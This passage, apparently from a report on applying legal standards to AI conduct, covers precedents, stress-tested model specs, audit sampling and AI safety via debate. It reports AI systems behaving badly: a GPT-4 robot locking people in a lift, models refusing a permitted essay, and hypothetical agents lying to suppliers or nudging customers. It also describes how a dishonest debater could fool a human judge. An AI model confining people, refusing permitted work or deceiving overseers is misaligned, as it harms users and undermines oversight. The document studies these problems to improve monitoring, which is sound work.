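| Games (Reddit) | +16.0 | +32.9 |
| AmItheAsshole (Reddit) | +3.3, not significant | +10.6, not significant |

Precedents clearly helped in every group except AmItheAsshole, where users ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Chen and Zhang suspect that its moderators tolerate doubtful comments, which would leave less for precedents to clarify, but they did not test this. Only 95 people took part across the five groups, so the size of each gain is uncertain.

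The gains among people depended on making the precedents binding. After reviewing the 15 past comments, each participant also gave a verdict without having to follow the precedents. In the four groups where binding precedents helped, these verdicts were no more accurate than verdicts based on the written rules, but in AmItheAsshole they were 20 points more accurate. An AI agent that can see relevant rulings but isn't required to follow them may therefore gain little from them. Chen and Zhang could not run this comparison on models because the precedents did not all fit into one prompt.

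Accuracy also depended on how many past comments the program retrieved. It levelled off at three in one group and at five in another, but was still rising at ten in Games. When the program retrieved very few, none of the precedents for some new comments had the right answer, so no choice among them could have been correct.

Chen and Zhang drew a random tenth of their data as precedents and another random tenth as test cases, so any kind of comment that was common in the test was also common among the precedents. Court decisions do not cover conduct so evenly. A test closer to the legal situation would use as precedents only comments whose authors had contested a removal, and try the method on a random sample of all comments. The drop in accuracy would measure the effect of that selection. The experiment supports extending past decisions to new conduct that resembles them, but gives no evidence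 about unfamiliar conduct. It also counts decisions as correct if they match what moderators or raters did, so a method that copied their prejudices would score well.

Researchers can also build a collection of cases without waiting for disputes. In 2023 K. J. Kevin Feng, with Chen, Zhang and others, proposed "case repositories" for AI systems. The builders would collect questions that people might ask a system, have experts identify the facts that matter, and use a language model to vary those facts to create new cases. Members of the public would then judge the cases. For the camping shop's battery pack, this could produce a case for every combination of warning, question, customer and price. But the proposal describes how to collect judgments and does not show that they predict later ones. The people judging would also have nothing at stake and no opposing lawyers to test their first impressions.

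### What models call reasonable

In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco asked 26 language models and 500 people to put numbers on 25 quantities that the law might judge by reasonableness, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. They did not use past cases. Each model answered each question 20 times. About half of the people gave the reasonable amount and the others gave the ideal amount, while the models gave only the reasonable amount.

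Patel and colleagues conclude that the models track human judgments fairly well. The typical answers were close on many questions, but the table shows some of the larger gaps.

| Reasonable amount | People (median) | Models (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Ban on working for a competitor after leaving a job | 6 months | 12 months |
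| Share of profits a carmaker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |

They say that no median was wildly different, which is hard to accept when one is nine times the other. They see signs that the models favour governments and companies. Another explanation is that the models repeat rules they have read. American immigration law gives the government 90 days to remove a person after a final order, and nearly every model answer on the landlord's notice was 24 hours, which California law presumes to be reasonable. If the models were repeating such rules, they were partly reporting the law, while the people were saying what seemed fair to them. A shopkeeper who wants to avoid a lawsuit may prefer to hear the law, but a jury applying a standard is supposed to say something closer to what seems fair.

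Models also agreed with one another far more than people did. On a city's fee for a permit to demonstrate in a park, at least half of the models' answers were exactly 50 dollars, while half of the people gave figures at least 75 dollars from the human median. The spread of answers differed significantly between models and people on 20 of the 25 questions. This uniformity could mislead anyone who relies on a model to predict a jury, because a single confident answer doesn't show that another jury from the same town might draw the line elsewhere.

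The models' answers also resembled those of older, white, male and more educated respondents slightly more than those of other people. On a similarity scale where 1 means an identical pattern, the averages were 0.706 for people with a degree and 0.687 for those without.

These results all concern short questions without facts. A court decides whether twenty minutes was too long for a traffic stop when the officer was waiting for an interpreter, not how long a reasonable stop lasts in general. The study does not show how models would account for facts like the wait for an interpreter.

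Hacohen and Elkin-Koren (2026), in *Majoritarian Signals*, propose that courts use models' typical answers as evidence of common understanding. Many legal standards depend on what most people do or expect, and surveys and expert witnesses, the usual ways of finding out, are costly and inconsistent. A model trained on an enormous body of text tends to reproduce the most frequent patterns in that text. In an earlier experiment, they and their colleagues trained an image generator on 10,000 pictures that each contained either two or ten circles. The generator could draw other numbers of circles but strongly favoured two and ten.

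Hacohen and Elkin-Koren do not think a model's answer should settle a case, and courts are also cautious about relying on common practice. In 1932 an American appeal court held a tugboat owner responsible for not carrying working radio receivers, although the industry had not generally adopted them. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren develop their methods for contracts and copyright, where ordinary usage matters more. Other scholars, including James Grimmelmann and Jonathan Choi, have warned against relying on language models even to interpret legal texts.

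The proposal has a particular weakness when a court is judging an AI system's conduct. A model's output about careful chatbot design is based partly on what AI companies have written about their own products, and the defendant may have trained the model. The court would then be consulting industry custom, and perhaps the defendant's view of it, while appearing to consult public opinion.

### Judgments when principles conflict

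Developers already apply broad principles to individual answers when they train models. Annotators choose the better of two possible answers to a user, and the developer trains the model to match their choices. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compares these annotators to judges, since both must decide what to do when principles conflict.

They examined two public collections of such choices, one released by Anthropic and the other called PKU-SafeRLHF, using a list of 21 principles that included being helpful and respecting human rights. For each pair of answers, OpenAI's GPT-4o model decided which answer, if either, each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of pairs. In the rest, either all the principles that favoured an answer favoured the same one, or no principle favoured either.

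When the principles agreed on which answer was better, human annotators chose the other one 28.9 percent of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4 percent of the time in the PKU data. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) treats them as cases where annotators misread or ignored the text, and argues that the principles a developer writes down can differ a good deal from those it enforces.

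"Arbitrary" is too strong a word for the annotators' choices, because neither collection came with a full list of the principles behind it and the researchers brought in the 21 from another project. An annotator who went against them may have had a good reason that was not on the list. The principles count as agreeing even when only one favours an answer and the other twenty favour neither. GPT-4o may also have misapplied some of them. When it chose between answers itself, it went against the agreed principles less than 1 percent of the time, which mainly shows that its choices match its own readings of the principles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against the agreed principles 9.3 percent of the time on Anthropic's data.

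To compare annotators' priorities, Buyl and colleagues ranked the 21 principles for each annotator by how often they prevailed in conflicts, then counted the pairs of principles that two annotators ranked in opposite orders. On Anthropic's data, GPT-4o and the human annotators ordered about 35 percent of the 210 pairs differently. DeepSeek-V3 and the human annotators differed on 53 percent, about what a random ranking would produce, but on only 16 percent in the PKU data.

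Training on past choices only partly passed on the human priorities. A common method first trains a reward model to score answers as the annotators would, then trains the chatbot to earn high scores. Two reward models that Buyl and colleagues trained on Anthropic's data disagreed with the human ranking on 14 and 21 percent of pairs. The chatbots trained with them disagreed on 71 and 44 percent, slightly more than before that training. An AI system trained on court opinions could likewise fail to pick up the judges' priorities, even if its reward model had learned them well.

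Buyl and colleagues also note that court precedent grows one case at a time, so later judges have a chance to correct it, whereas a trained model applies its priorities in millions of conversations at once.

### Methods from statutory interpretation

When a legal text is ambiguous, judges use conventions called canons of interpretation, such as reading a provision in light of the whole statute. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tests whether canons make AI systems more consistent. It begins with a conversation in which GPT-4 played a robot lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, the first of which forbids letting a human come to harm. The robot had heard of a deadly virus and an order to stay indoors. When a couple asked for the lobby, it locked them in the lift to protect them, then later released them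 because further confinement might do more harm.

He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models. Five openly available models judged whether the replies in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. The rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit" split the judges in more than 85 percent of conversations. Many of these disagreements may have been about whether the rule applied, since a helpful reply about a spreadsheet, for example, doesn't indicate any desire.

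They measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when the judges are unanimous and rises as they divide more evenly:

D = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of judges who reach verdict y. With five judges and a yes-or-no verdict, a four-to-one split scores 0.72 and a three-to-two split scores 0.97.

He and his colleagues then tested the five most divisive rules on 5,000 conversations, instructing all the judges to follow the same method of interpretation. They tried twelve methods, including a narrow reading close to the text and a broad reading based on the rule's purpose. The judges disagreed most, or nearly most, when given no method. For some rules, many of the methods improved agreement, but for the one about humanity's benefit, only a few did. A legal system that chose one method for every standard would therefore get uneven results.

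Rewriting the rules appeared to work better. A language model proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept those that produced the least disagreement among twelve interpreters. A rule to "minimize long-term risks for humanity" became a rule to "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity", and its average entropy fell from 0.337 to 0.016. This is equivalent to one of the twelve interpreters dissenting in one conversation out of 26. But the interpreters were all the same model with different instructions, so the result does not show that separately trained models would agree.

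Rewriting a rule to make it clearer can change what it requires. One original rule required replies to discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty, while the new version only forbids promoting or condoning them. A soup recipe complies with the new version but arguably not with the original, which may be why the interpreters stopped disagreeing. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change of meaning. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistency does not guarantee that a rule still does what its writer intended. Courts face the same problem when they replace "reasonable care" with a precise test, but they have to explain the choice in public.

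### Disputes written to order

The conversations in that experiment came from ordinary use, where hard cases are mixed with easy ones. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) deliberately created hard cases. They started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests that brought the two values in a pair into conflict. In one request, a user with a board meeting in half an hour wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve the company's IT costs.

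The process yielded more than 410,000 requests. Zhang and colleagues gave them to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored each reply from 0 to 6 on how far it favoured each value. They took a wide spread of scores as a sign that the models' instructions left the matter open. This is a form of active learning that uses disagreement among the models to choose which cases to judge.

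To test the idea, they checked the replies of five OpenAI models against the company's rulebook, the Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 judged the replies by majority vote. The table shows how often the judges found a violation or could not rule one out.

| 1,000 requests drawn from | At least one model flagged | All five models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 23.9% | 1.1% |
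| Those that divided the twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| Those that divided the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

When five different replies to a request all fail, the rulebook may be flawed. Zhang and colleagues found requests where helping broke a safety rule and refusing broke the rule to assume good intentions. In other cases, all the replies passed although some were much more useful, because the rulebook did not distinguish between them. For example, when a user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every model refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe.

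The judges often disagreed too. Any two gave the same verdict 68 to 77 percent of the time. In one case a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 found no false statement in it, while Claude 4 Sonnet held that leaving out established theories was itself inaccurate. Lawyers argue over the same question when a seller's statement is true but incomplete.

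Chen and Zhang had reliable answers only for familiar kinds of conduct. Zhang and colleagues could invent unfamiliar conduct, but no court or community had decided which replies were right. Their judges' verdicts show where a written standard is unclear but are much weaker evidence of what it requires.

Searching for disagreement among models also selects cases, much as settlement keeps disputes out of court when both sides expect the same result. The search misses requests to which every model gives the same bad reply. Zhang and colleagues report that all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec tells them to present views from across the range of opinion. One could defend the refusal by citing the Model Spec's demand for factual accuracy, but a search for disagreement would have missed the case.

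The requests that divide models least can still account for many of the cases in which every model fails, if there are enough such requests. The five OpenAI models all failed together on 9.7 percent of the requests that divided them most and 0.7 percent of those that divided them least. If 1,000 of 10,000 requests belonged to the first group and the other 9,000 to the second, the first would contain 97 of these shared failures and the second 63. A search confined to the first group would then miss 39 percent of them.

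The proportion could be even higher, because the judges are also language models, and one of them, o3, judged its own replies. If models are as uniform as Patel and colleagues found, the judges may also accept a mistake that all five OpenAI models make, and neither count would include it. The requests are unrepresentative in another way, because safety filters blocked many that involved serious biological or chemical risks before anyone could test them.

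This kind of search can miss errors that all the models make, as the camping shop's battery claim shows. If the product page wrongly states that the pack runs a fridge for ten hours, twelve models reading that page will probably all repeat it, and no one will flag their replies because they agree. Zhang and colleagues' sample of 1,000 requests drawn from the whole pool avoids part of the problem because it includes requests on which the models agree. Catching the battery error would also require a judge who does not rely on the product page, such as a person who tests the pack with a fridge.

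## Judging large volumes of conduct by samples and appeals

An auditor can estimate how often an AI agent breaks a legal standard, without waiting for lawsuits, by drawing actions at random from the agent's logs and having people judge each one. This avoids the selection bias in court records because every action has the same chance of being chosen, whether or not anyone noticed the harm or could afford a lawyer. However, a sample of practical size can still miss rare violations entirely.

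### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a reviewer examines n randomly chosen actions and finds no violation. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a random sample contains no violations, the 95 percent upper limit on the violation rate is about 3 divided by the sample size. Federal courts held 1,681 civil trials in 2025. If a reviewer checked that many AI actions at random and found no violations, the rate could still be 0.18 percent, or 1.8 million violations per billion actions. At ChatGPT's estimated 31 billion messages a week, that would be about 55 million violations a week.

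| Random actions reviewed, all clean | Upper bound on violation rate | Violations possible per billion actions |
|---|---|---|
| 385 | 0.78% | 7.8 million |
| 1,681 | 0.18% | 1.8 million |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1,000 |

The total number of actions does not affect the bound, provided it is much larger than the sample. Brain, Doyle and Doles (2025) make a similar point to lawyers in *Statistical sampling in 'Big Data' litigation*. A sample of 385 is enough to estimate a yes-or-no proportion within five percentage points, at 95 percent confidence, for a population of any size. That sample could estimate the share of battery replies that included a warning, but it is far too small to measure an error that occurs once in 100,000 replies.

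Small samples are good for finding common violations. If 1 percent of an agent's replies broke the standard, a reviewer who checked 385 of them would have only about a 2 percent chance of finding no violations. Ruling out rare violations costs far more. At five dollars each, three million reviews would cost 15 million dollars, which a large AI developer could pay but is more than the camping shop could.

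The bound also assumes that the reviewer never misses a violation. If she catches only half of them, the upper bound doubles to 6/n. Conversely, a reviewer who wrongly condemns 1 percent of lawful replies will report about 17 violations in a sample of 1,681 even if the sample contains none. A sample from September is weak evidence about conduct in October if the developer updated the model in between.

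### Sampling more where the risk is

An auditor can learn more from the same number of reviews by dividing the actions into groups and sampling the risky groups more heavily. Suppose the shop's agent sends a million replies a year. In 50,000 of them it states how long a battery will run something, and the other 950,000 concern delivery, returns and similar matters. The auditor can review only 2,000. A simple random sample would include only about 100 battery replies, so she reviews 1,000 from each group instead.

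She finds 40 violations among the battery replies and 2 among the others. Added together, these make 42 violations in 2,000 reviews, or 2.1 percent, but that figure is far too high because she deliberately looked where the trouble was. To correct it, she counts each battery reply as 50 replies and each of the others as 950:

(40 × 50) + (2 × 950) = 3,900 violations in a million replies, or 0.39 percent

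The earlier correction for medical malpractice trials used the same arithmetic, but here the auditor set the chances of selection herself.

Heavier sampling narrows the margin of error on the 4 percent battery violation rate to about 1.2 points, compared with nearly 4 points from 100 reviews. But the estimate of the yearly total is hardly more precise than a simple random sample would have given, because almost half of that total is extrapolated from two replies. Allowing for chance, the true number of violations outside the battery group could be anywhere from about 200 to 6,900. Reviewing about 375 battery replies and 1,625 others would have given the most precise total. The auditor therefore has to decide whether she cares more about the total or the worst group, which depends partly on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

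She also has to review some delivery replies, however safe they seem, because weighting cannot correct for a group with no reviews.

### Courts that tried a sample of cases

American judges have sometimes tried samples of lawsuits. In the late 1980s a federal court in Beaumont, Texas, had about 3,000 suits from insulation and construction workers and their families against makers of asbestos products. The judge calculated that trying them at ten a week would take four and a half years. He tried a sample instead, as the Fifth Circuit's *Cimino v. Raymark Industries, Inc.* (1998) describes.

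One jury heard ten cases in full and found, for the whole group, that the products were defective because they lacked an adequate warning. Two other juries then heard 160 cases, which the judge had drawn at random from five disease groups, and decided how much each plaintiff had lost. Each of the remaining plaintiffs was to receive the average award for their disease.

| Disease | Cases in the class | Cases in the sample | Average award |
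|---|---|---|---|
| Mesothelioma | 32 | 15 | $1,224,333 |
| Lung cancer | 186 | 25 | $545,200 |
| Other cancers | 58 | 20 | $917,785 |
| Asbestosis | 1,050 | 50 | $543,783 |
| Pleural disease | 972 | 50 | $558,900 |

The plan sampled the rare cancers much more heavily than the common diseases, so the average of all 160 awards, about $659,000, overstates the typical loss. Weighting each disease by its number of cases gives an average of about $569,000.

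The appeal court rejected the plan. Texas law, which concerned "individuals, not groups", required each plaintiff to prove that a particular defendant's product had made him ill, and how much he had lost. The defendant had a constitutional right to have a jury decide those questions. The judge had instead told the sample juries to assume that each plaintiff had breathed in enough asbestos. The evidence that the sample was representative was also weak. A statistician had compared the sampled and unsampled cases on 12 characteristics, using data from the plaintiffs' lawyers, and he was unsure what one of the characteristics meant.

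Saks and Blanck (1992), in *Justice Improved*, had defended this way of trying mass injury claims. They argued that any verdict is only one of those that different juries might have reached, so an average of many verdicts can be more accurate than the one from a plaintiff's own trial. This is a good argument about random variation between juries, but it does not cover workers whose illness had another cause or who lost far more than the average.

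The Supreme Court was more favourable to sampling in *Tyson Foods, Inc. v. Bouaphakeo* (2016). Workers at an Iowa pork plant claimed overtime pay for time spent putting on and taking off protective gear. Tyson had not recorded that time, so the workers' expert analysed 744 video recordings and estimated it at 18 minutes a day in two departments and 21.25 minutes in a third. A second expert added the relevant average to each worker's recorded hours. For example, a worker in the third department with 39.125 recorded hours over six days gained 2.125 hours for the gear, less one hour that Tyson had already paid for. The total was 40.25 hours, a quarter of an hour over the overtime threshold. Under this method, 212 workers remained below the threshold and had no claim.

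The Court allowed the sample because each of the 3,344 workers could have used it in an individual suit. It contrasted the case with *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, in which about 1.5 million women who had worked under many different managers tried to sue together for discrimination. None of those women could have proved her own claim by describing how a manager at another store had treated someone else.

Replies from one AI agent seem more like the work at Tyson's plant than the decisions made in Wal-Mart's stores, because the same model and instructions produced them all. But Tyson's workers needed an average because their employer had kept no records, whereas an agent's log usually contains the exact words each customer saw. If the retailer still has the log, a court could question the need for an average. Customers would have a better argument for sampling if the retailer had deleted its logs, and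 that would give companies a reason to keep them.

### Audits of doctors' bills and veterans' claims

Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, routinely uses samples to recover money. A contractor examines some of a clinic's bills, finds the average overpayment and multiplies it by the total number of bills. Federal law mostly limits this method to clinics that have a sustained or high level of error, or that kept making mistakes after the programme tried to teach them the rules.

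Under Medicare's manual, contractors should usually demand less than their best estimate of the overpayment. They use the lower end of a confidence range, which the true overpayment should exceed about nine times in ten. For example, if 100 bills sampled from 10,000 show an average overpayment of 40 dollars, with a standard error of 8 dollars, the best estimate is 400,000 dollars, but the demand would be about 298,000. The government bears the cost of an imprecise sample, and can recover more by drawing a larger one.

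Averages are easier to defend here than in the asbestos cases because a single clinic owes the whole sum to a single programme. Mistakes about individual bills can cancel out, and the clinic can appeal against the findings on the sampled bills. If a retailer's AI agent misled 40,000 customers, a sample could likewise set the total that the retailer pays. But the money would be owed to many separate people, as in the asbestos cases, and someone would still have to divide it fairly.

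Sampling can also be used to check decision-makers. The Board of Veterans' Appeals hears appeals from veterans whose claims for benefits have failed. For nearly 15 years its quality office drew 5 percent of judges' draft decisions at random, and staff lawyers wrote to the judge when they found a legal error, so that the judge could correct it before issuing the decision. A 2019 study of the programme by Daniel Ho and colleagues used records of almost 600,000 cases. Because the selection was random, they could attribute any difference between reviewed and unreviewed decisions to the review.

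Ho and colleagues found that the review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often a court reversed the board. They blame the programme's design. The board also used the reviews to report how accurate its decisions were, so each error that the reviewers flagged made the board look worse. AI developers that audit their own systems and publish the results have a similar incentive. Random selection prevents them from choosing flattering cases, but they can still judge the selected cases leniently.

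### Meta's Oversight Board

Another way to choose cases is to let users appeal and have a panel pick from the appeals. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up the Oversight Board to review its decisions to remove or keep posts. In 2023 users sent the board about 400,000 appeals, and it published 53 decisions, roughly one for every 7,500 appeals. The board looks for cases that are difficult, affect many people or raise important questions about Meta's rules.

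Meta's Oversight Board has overturned the company in most of the cases it has decided, but we can learn almost nothing from this about how often Meta gets an ordinary post wrong. Users appeal only when they notice a decision and care about it, and the board then prefers doubtful cases. A random sample of 1,000 removed posts would give a much better estimate of Meta's error rate. But most of those posts would probably be spam and other easy cases, so they would do little to clarify the rules.

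The board resembles the higher court in Callander and Clark's model, which uses a few well-chosen decisions to guide many others. Meta has to follow the board's decision on the post itself, and has promised to apply it to identical posts in the same context where feasible. The board's broader policy recommendations do not bind the company.

An AI company could use both appeals and sampling. It could make answers easy for users to contest, then sample the contested and uncontested answers separately. Appeals would direct reviewers to the mistakes people notice. Sampling the uncontested answers would cover customers who never complain, like the one who blames her warm fridge on a hot night.

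### Test trials that the parties left

A court can choose its sample carefully and still lose it when cases settle before trial, as the litigation over social media in Los Angeles shows. More than 3,300 people there claim that Meta, Google's YouTube, Snap and TikTok designed their platforms to be addictive and harmed children. Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who is supervising the cases together, began with bellwether trials, in which a court tries individual cases chosen from many similar ones to show how the rest might come out. In *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026), law professor Eric Goldman says such trials should show whether the other claims are likely to succeed and what each is worth.

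In March 2026, the jury in the first trial found Instagram and YouTube responsible for harm to a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., according to the Los Angeles Times' *Instagram, YouTube found liable in lawsuit* (2026). The jury deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days. It awarded her $6 million, with $4.2 million to come from Meta and $1.8 million from Google. Meta is appealing.

No other individual test case in Los Angeles had reached a verdict by early November. A teenager known as R.K.C. settled with three of the companies and then dropped his claim against Meta five days before his scheduled trial, according to Law360's *Teen Drops Meta Mental Health Suit Ahead Of Bellwether Trial*. In August a 15-year-old known as P.M-Y. dropped her claims against three companies. Claims Journal's *Teen Drops Lawsuit Against Meta, Google and Snap Ahead of Trial* (2026) reports that the companies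 said they had paid her nothing, and that Meta said her mental health condition began before she used social media. Her lawyer said she wanted to get on with her life.

That left two plaintiffs, S.J. and K.D.B., for a joint trial in the autumn. Meta settled with S.J. first, then with K.D.B. on 30 October, during jury selection. Snap, the last defendant, settled with both on 2 November, two days before opening statements, according to The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026).

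| Plaintiff | Jury verdict | Settled | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| K.G.M. | Meta, YouTube | Snap, TikTok | None |
| R.K.C. | None | Snap, TikTok, YouTube | Meta |
| P.M-Y. | None | TikTok | Meta, Snap, YouTube |
| S.J. | None | All four | None |
| K.D.B. | None | All four | None |

Counting each plaintiff's claim against each company separately, 2 of the 20 claims reached a verdict. Goldman says that when parties drop out of a sample, "we still don't get the data that we need." Gregory Dickinson, another law professor, told Bansal that companies were settling even cases they might win, to avoid the risk of a huge verdict. If all 3,300 claims were worth as much as K.G.M.'s, they would total about $20 billion, so each company has far more at stake in a test trial than the teenager suing it. The Straits Times reports that settling also kept executives, including Mark Zuckerberg, off the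 witness stand.

Replacing sampled cases that the parties settle or drop would not solve the problem, because the parties could do the same with the replacements. Judges in thirteenth-century England took verdicts on cases that had already settled, but a modern court would seldom do so. Researchers could instead ask experts to read the files from the cases that left the sample, as Studdert and Mello did with malpractice claims, if the parties would release them.

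Another problem is that one case may not be a good guide to others. When lawyers for the last two plaintiffs asked for a joint trial, a Meta lawyer objected that the two were "fundamentally different cases", according to Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*. If two cases from the same docket differ that much, a single verdict is weak evidence about 3,300 others. The ChatGPT suits before one judge in San Francisco could have both problems.

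An audit of logs avoids the first problem, because neither the user nor the company can remove a reply from the sample by settling. But the auditor must draw the sample from complete logs, and a company that controls the logs can leave records out.

### Automated graders and a small human sample

People can review only a small part of what AI systems do, whereas a language model can grade all of it. The trouble is that the model makes mistakes, and a million grades from a biased grader give a very precise wrong answer. In 2023 Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published a way to correct for this, called prediction-powered inference. The model grades everything, people judge a small random sample, and the difference between the two on that sample corrects the overall result:

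corrected rate = grader's rate on all actions + average of (human verdict − grader's verdict) on the sample

Suppose a grader flags 3 percent of a million replies as violations. People then judge 1,000 replies chosen at random from the million and disagree with the grader on six, clearing five that it flagged and finding a violation in one that it passed. They find four fewer violations in the sample than the grader did, which lowers the estimated rate by 0.4 percentage points, to 2.6 percent. The standard error is about 0.25 points, compared with 0.5 for an estimate based on the 1,000 human judgments alone. Reducing the error to 0.25 points with human judgments alone would take about four times as many reviews.

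The gain depends on how often the grader is wrong relative to how often violations happen. With about 26 disagreements in the same 1,000 replies, the grader would have added nothing to the human sample. So graders help least with the rarest violations, where auditors most need help. Even if people and the grader agreed on all 1,000 replies, the 3/n bound would apply to the grader's errors, so it could still be wrong about as many as 3,000 of the million replies.

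The method works even with an inaccurate grader, as long as humans judge a random sample that the developer has not used to train the grader. If a language model were too lenient towards other language models, its verdicts would differ from the human ones, and the method would correct for this. But the method assumes that the human verdicts are right, and reviewers who see the grader's verdict first may agree with it for that reason.

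### Debate over a single step

A single case can be too long or technical for a person to judge. An agent that negotiates with a supplier for a week may leave a log of a thousand steps. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed training two AI systems to win a debate against each other in front of a human judge. The judge doesn't have to read the whole log, because each debater has a reason to point out the other's weakest claim.

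Suppose one debater claims that the agent negotiated honestly throughout, and its opponent says that the agent lied in the second half of the log. The first debater denies it, so the opponent says which quarter of the log contains the lie, and they keep halving the section in this way. Ten rounds are enough to narrow a thousand steps down to one, a message in which the agent told the supplier that a shipment had arrived damaged. The judge then checks only that message against the delivery record. If the shipment was intact, the opponent wins.

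Irving and his colleagues compared this with results in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve. A judge working alone can verify an answer that comes with a short proof. If two perfect debaters argued the question, the same judge could in principle settle a much larger class of questions, including who would win certain long games. In a small experiment, they showed a simple image classifier only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9 percent when two debaters chose them.

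Akbir Khan and colleagues tested the idea with language models in 2024. The debaters could read a story, while the judges answered questions about it without seeing the full text. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without help. Each question had a known answer, unlike most questions about whether conduct was reasonable.

Unlike litigants, debaters always have equal stakes, because the designers make one side's win the other's loss. Debaters also can't settle, so debate removes some of the selection effects found in lawsuits. Someone still has to choose which logs to debate, and the obvious way is to sample them at random.

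The method assumes that an honest debater can beat a dishonest one, which may not always be true. Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 how a dishonest debater could build a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can find. Two copies of the same model might also overlook the same lie. Some bad conduct also has no single bad step. An agent may use twenty small nudges, each harmless, to sell an anxious customer a battery twice the size she needs, and a judge who looks at only one nudge will approve it.

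### Measuring violations of an unsettled standard

All these methods need someone to say what counts as a violation. Suppose two reviewers judge the same 10,000 battery replies, and one condemns any overstatement while the other allows overstatements of up to 15 percent. The first might report a violation rate of 3 percent and the second 0.4 percent. Reviewing a million replies would make both figures more precise but would not bring them closer together. The auditor could publish both, but she could not use the sample to decide which reviewer is right about the law.

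The courts that used samples had to settle such questions separately. Before anyone calculated an average in the asbestos litigation, a jury decided that the products needed a better warning. In the Tyson case, 744 videos showed how long the workers took to put on their gear, but not whether this counted as work. The jury decided that it did at the start and end of the day, but not during meal breaks.
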